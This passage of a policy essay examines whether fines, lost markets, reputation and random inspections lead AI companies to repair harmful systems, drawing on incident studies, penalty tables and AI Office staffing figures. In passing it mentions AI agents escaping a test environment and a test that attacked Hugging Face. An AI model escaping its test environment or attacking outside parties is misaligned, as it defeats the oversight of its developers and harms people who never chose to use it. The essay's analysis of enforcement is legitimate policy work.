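Mumtaz and colleagues searched the same database for signs of monitoring and found a recall, suspension or removal in 57.5 per cent of their 480 incidents. That is nearly three times Perez's rate, but the two studies counted different things.

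Mumtaz and colleagues used a keyword search to find withdrawals, and most of those they counted came after the harm. Such a search would have found the mall's decision to dock its robots if the accident had fallen within the study period. It can also return articles in which critics only demand a suspension.

The samples also differ. Mumtaz and colleagues excluded scams, impersonation and misinformation, while Perez included such cases if AI was central to the harm. Often no single provider can withdraw anything in these cases. For example, a fake video of a politician may spread through dozens of sites, whereas the owner of a faulty hiring tool can switch it off.

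Neither figure measures how often companies corrected their systems, because a company can repair a system without stopping it, or stop it for a week and bring it back unchanged.

### What companies and regulators did afterwards

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, came closer to measuring correction. They took 1,060 incidents up to December 2024 from the AIAAIC repository, another public collection, and looked for any response by companies, regulators or others. They developed ten categories by reading 200 of the incidents closely, then used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to apply them to the whole set.

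The most common response was a public statement by those responsible for the harm, in 51 per cent of incidents. Actual changes were much rarer:

- a change to the system's design in 10.6 per cent
- removal of content or recall of a product in 11.4 per cent
- permanent or long-term discontinuation in 4.4 per cent
- compensation in 6.1 per cent
- a penalty, such as a fine or a ban, in 10.8 per cent

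At most 26 per cent of incidents led to a change in what was offered, and that figure assumes no incident appears under more than one of the first three headings. The share in which the system itself changed must be lower, because "removal" includes taking down a single harmful image.

Regulators were responsible for penalties in 9.5 per cent of incidents but took part in design changes, removals or discontinuations in at most 3.3 per cent. The data probably exaggerate this gap, since a company that redesigns its product under pressure from a regulator may be recorded as having acted alone. Still, the figures are consistent with the Italian ChatGPT case, where the fine and the correction were separate events.

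When Xiao and colleagues checked the model against human coding of 200 incidents, it was right about the action 87 per cent of the time and about who took it 79 per cent of the time. Errors matter most for rare categories such as discontinuation. If the model wrongly recorded a discontinuation in 2 per cent of the incidents without one, those errors would account for about 20 of the 47 it found. News reports also miss changes that companies don't announce. And the study can't show whether a repair worked. Waymo's school bus update would count as a design change whether or not it fixed the problem.

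### When a fine is worth avoiding

Enforcement could still do a lot of good that no incident database records, if companies repair their systems because they fear it. But the data from Mumtaz and colleagues don't support their suggestion that binding duties backed by penalties outperform voluntary ones. They left undecided most of the incidents covered by EU data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, and found slightly more breaches than compliance among the rest. They rated 48.8 per cent of incidents as closely aligned with a voluntary American framework, mainly because companies had withdrawn systems after the harm.

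A simple calculation shows what a fine has to achieve. Suppose a provider with a turnover of €20 billion discovers a fault just before a release. Delaying the release to repair it would cost €50 million. The largest fine for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models would be 3 per cent of turnover, or €600 million. If the company cares only about the fine, it will repair the fault when the chance of paying exceeds

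50 / 600 ≈ 8.3 per cent

A company pays a fine only if the authority learns of the breach, proves it, decides to impose a fine and wins any appeal. If each of these four steps has an even chance, the company pays in about 6 per cent of cases, and it's cheaper to release the faulty model.

The calculation also assumes the maximum fine, which authorities seldom impose. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. That law allows fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover, and Google's parent company took in about $400 billion in 2025, so the fine was roughly a fortieth of the maximum. A fortieth of €600 million is €15 million, so even a company certain to be fined would lose less by paying than by accepting a €50 million delay.

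American penalties are mostly smaller. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation is 0.005 per cent of that revenue. Several bills in Congress would set daily penalties instead. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced one on 24 September 2026 that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The article's summary gives the maximum penalty as $250,000 "per violation, per day", but the body gives it only as a daily amount. A company with four open violations could owe up to $1 million a day on the first reading and $250,000 on the second.

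Warner's separate bill would make developers give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) puts the fine at no less than $100,000 for each day a model stays available in breach of the rules. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill would impose a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). In the House, the draft Great American AI Act would set a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

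The table shows how much non-compliance it would take for each penalty to match a repair that costs the same provider 50 million euros or dollars.

| Law or bill | Penalty | What it takes to reach 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher | One fine (maximum €1.4 billion) |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | One fine (maximum €600 million) |
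| EU AI Act, ignoring an AI Office order about a system it supervises | Up to 5% of average daily turnover, per day | 19 days |
| California, SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | 50 violations |
| New York, RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | 18 violations |
| Texas, violations that cannot be cured | $80,000 to $200,000 per violation | 250 violations |
| South Korea, ignoring a corrective order | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | About 2,500 fines |
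| Schatz and Warner bill | Up to $250,000 per violation, per day | 200 days for one violation |
| Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act (bill) | At least $100,000 a day | 500 days at the minimum |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | At least $1 million a day | 50 days at the minimum |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | $1 million per violation | 50 violations |

Daily penalties encourage correction more than their size suggests. Under SB 53, a company owes the same for a violation whether it repairs the fault tomorrow or next year. Under the Schatz and Warner bill, the penalty for one violation would be $2.5 million if the company repaired the fault after ten days and $91 million if it took a year. Warner's other bill ties the penalty even more directly to the remedy, because withdrawing the model would stop the fine from growing. However, daily penalties do little to correct an undiscovered fault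 unless the authority can fine the company for every day since the breach began.

### Losses beyond the fine

Losing a market can cost far more than a fine. If the EU accounts for a quarter of the invented provider's turnover, three months without European customers would cost it €1.25 billion in revenue. Adding the maximum fine brings the total to €1.85 billion, and the chance of enforcement above which a repair saves money on average falls from 8.3 to 2.7 per cent. Some companies in earlier cases responded to this kind of pressure. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's terms within a month to get back into Italy, long before it was fined.

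Concern for reputation can lead a company to withdraw an AI system even when no law requires it. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began producing racist posts. But reputation protects some people better than others. Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues estimated in 2008 that when American companies falsified their accounts and the authorities acted, reputational damage cost the companies more than 7.5 times as much as all the legal penalties. In 2005, Karpoff and two other economists had found almost no such effect for companies that broke environmental rules. Investors and customers avoid a firm that may cheat them, but they are less concerned about a firm whose pollution harms other people.

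The welfare applicants are in the same position as the people beside the river. They didn't choose the screening product and can't switch to another, and the agency that chose it may be satisfied with it. Hugging Face is in this position too, because it was not a customer of the test that attacked it.

Private lawsuits can fill part of this gap. Xiao and colleagues found that people took legal action over 16.6 per cent of incidents, although few of those cases had been resolved. In the EU, a revised product liability directive will cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People will be able to claim for injury, damaged property or lost data without showing that the maker was careless. The directive does not cover the refusal of a benefit, so the welfare applicants would need another legal route.

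The calculation also omits factors that weaken deterrence. A delay that lets a rival launch first may cost much more than €50 million, and the managers who make the decision may have left by the time an authority imposes a fine.

### Random inspections in California

There is no good experiment on whether enforcement makes AI companies correct their systems, but there is one on workplace safety. California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not selected.

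After an inspection, the injury rate fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. There was no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close. This is strong evidence because the firms were selected for inspection at random. Ordinary inspections tend to follow accidents, and a firm will often improve after an unusually bad year whether or not it is inspected.

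Fines probably don't explain the whole effect, because American workplace safety fines are often only a few thousand dollars. Inspectors also tell owners exactly what to fix, such as a machine that lacks a guard.

This applies best to deployers. Thousands of employers, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems for similar tasks, so an authority could choose some at random, check whether staff can overrule the software in practice, and later compare their error rates with those of the organisations it didn't visit. New York City could have done this for hiring tools, but it relied on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. The approach applies less well to developers of general-purpose models, because there are only a few dozen of them, too few for an experiment to detect a 9 per cent improvement. Faults are also harder to find and fix. An inspector can see a missing guard on a machine in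 a minute, but may need thousands of tests to find a fault in a model, and the developer may not know how to fix it.

The Californian study also measured only what happened at the firms that the agency inspected. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson examined whether enforcement changes the behaviour of other firms. From 2009 the federal workplace safety agency issued press releases when its penalties passed a certain threshold. He compared what happened around workplaces with penalties just above and just below that threshold, and found that publicity led other workplaces to comply better and have fewer injuries. He estimated that the agency would have needed 210 additional inspections to achieve as much as one press release.

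That is a reason to publish findings about AI promptly and in detail. A notice that explains how one company's agents got out of a test environment lets every other developer check their own test environments the same week. The effect may be weaker than in workplace safety, because developers already read about each other's failures in the news, often before an authority has made any findings.

### Staff at the AI Office

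How likely a company is to face enforcement depends partly on how many people are available to do it. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the unit of the EU's AI Office that evaluates the most advanced models has 36 staff. McNeil reported 38 additional staff for the Office as a whole, and it isn't clear how many of them will work in that unit. The Office already had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on research funding and the promotion of AI rather than enforcement.

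Suppose half of a 36-person unit works on investigations, each investigation occupies six people for a year, and the unit supervises 30 providers. The unit can then investigate three providers, or 10 per cent, each year. If half of the investigations end in a maximum fine, a provider's yearly chance of being fined is 5 per cent, below the 8.3 per cent needed in the earlier example. Doubling the staff would raise it to 10 per cent, which is just enough. In practice the chance will vary between providers, because the Office will concentrate on companies with visible problems, such as those whose agents have been in the headlines, and is less likely to investigate a company with a fault that nobody has noticed.

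Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission in May that the Office's resources didn't match the scale and complexity of its tasks. More staff alone would not have solved the Office's earlier trouble getting access to models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

### Political pressure

In the United States the larger penalties exist only in bills. Schatz and Warner, with Senator Andy Kim, tried to force a Senate vote on theirs (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). By early October the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote. *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation when the heads of the largest AI companies came to the White House on 29 September. Any bill that doesn't pass by early January 2027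 will lapse.

EU law provides for penalties, but the EU risks retaliation if it imposes them on American companies. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative named European companies that might face fees or restrictions in response to the EU's digital rules, including SAP, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral. After the Commission fined Google in July, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs.

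Neither threat was about the AI Act, under which the Commission has yet to fine a model provider. But the potential cost of tariffs gives the Commission reason to hesitate. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. An extra tariff of one percentage point on those goods would cost about €5.3 billion a year, nearly nine times the maximum fine for the invented provider. Carmakers, drug companies and their American customers would bear that cost, though they have no influence over how an AI developer tests its models.

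This pressure probably pushes the Commission towards settlements, which attract less attention than fines. Settlements can work as well as fines for correcting AI systems, provided the commitments are specific enough to check. But a company has less reason to offer specific commitments if it believes its own government will punish the EU for insisting on them. American companies may be less able to count on that protection when the EU restricts a dangerous model, because the US government itself forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026.
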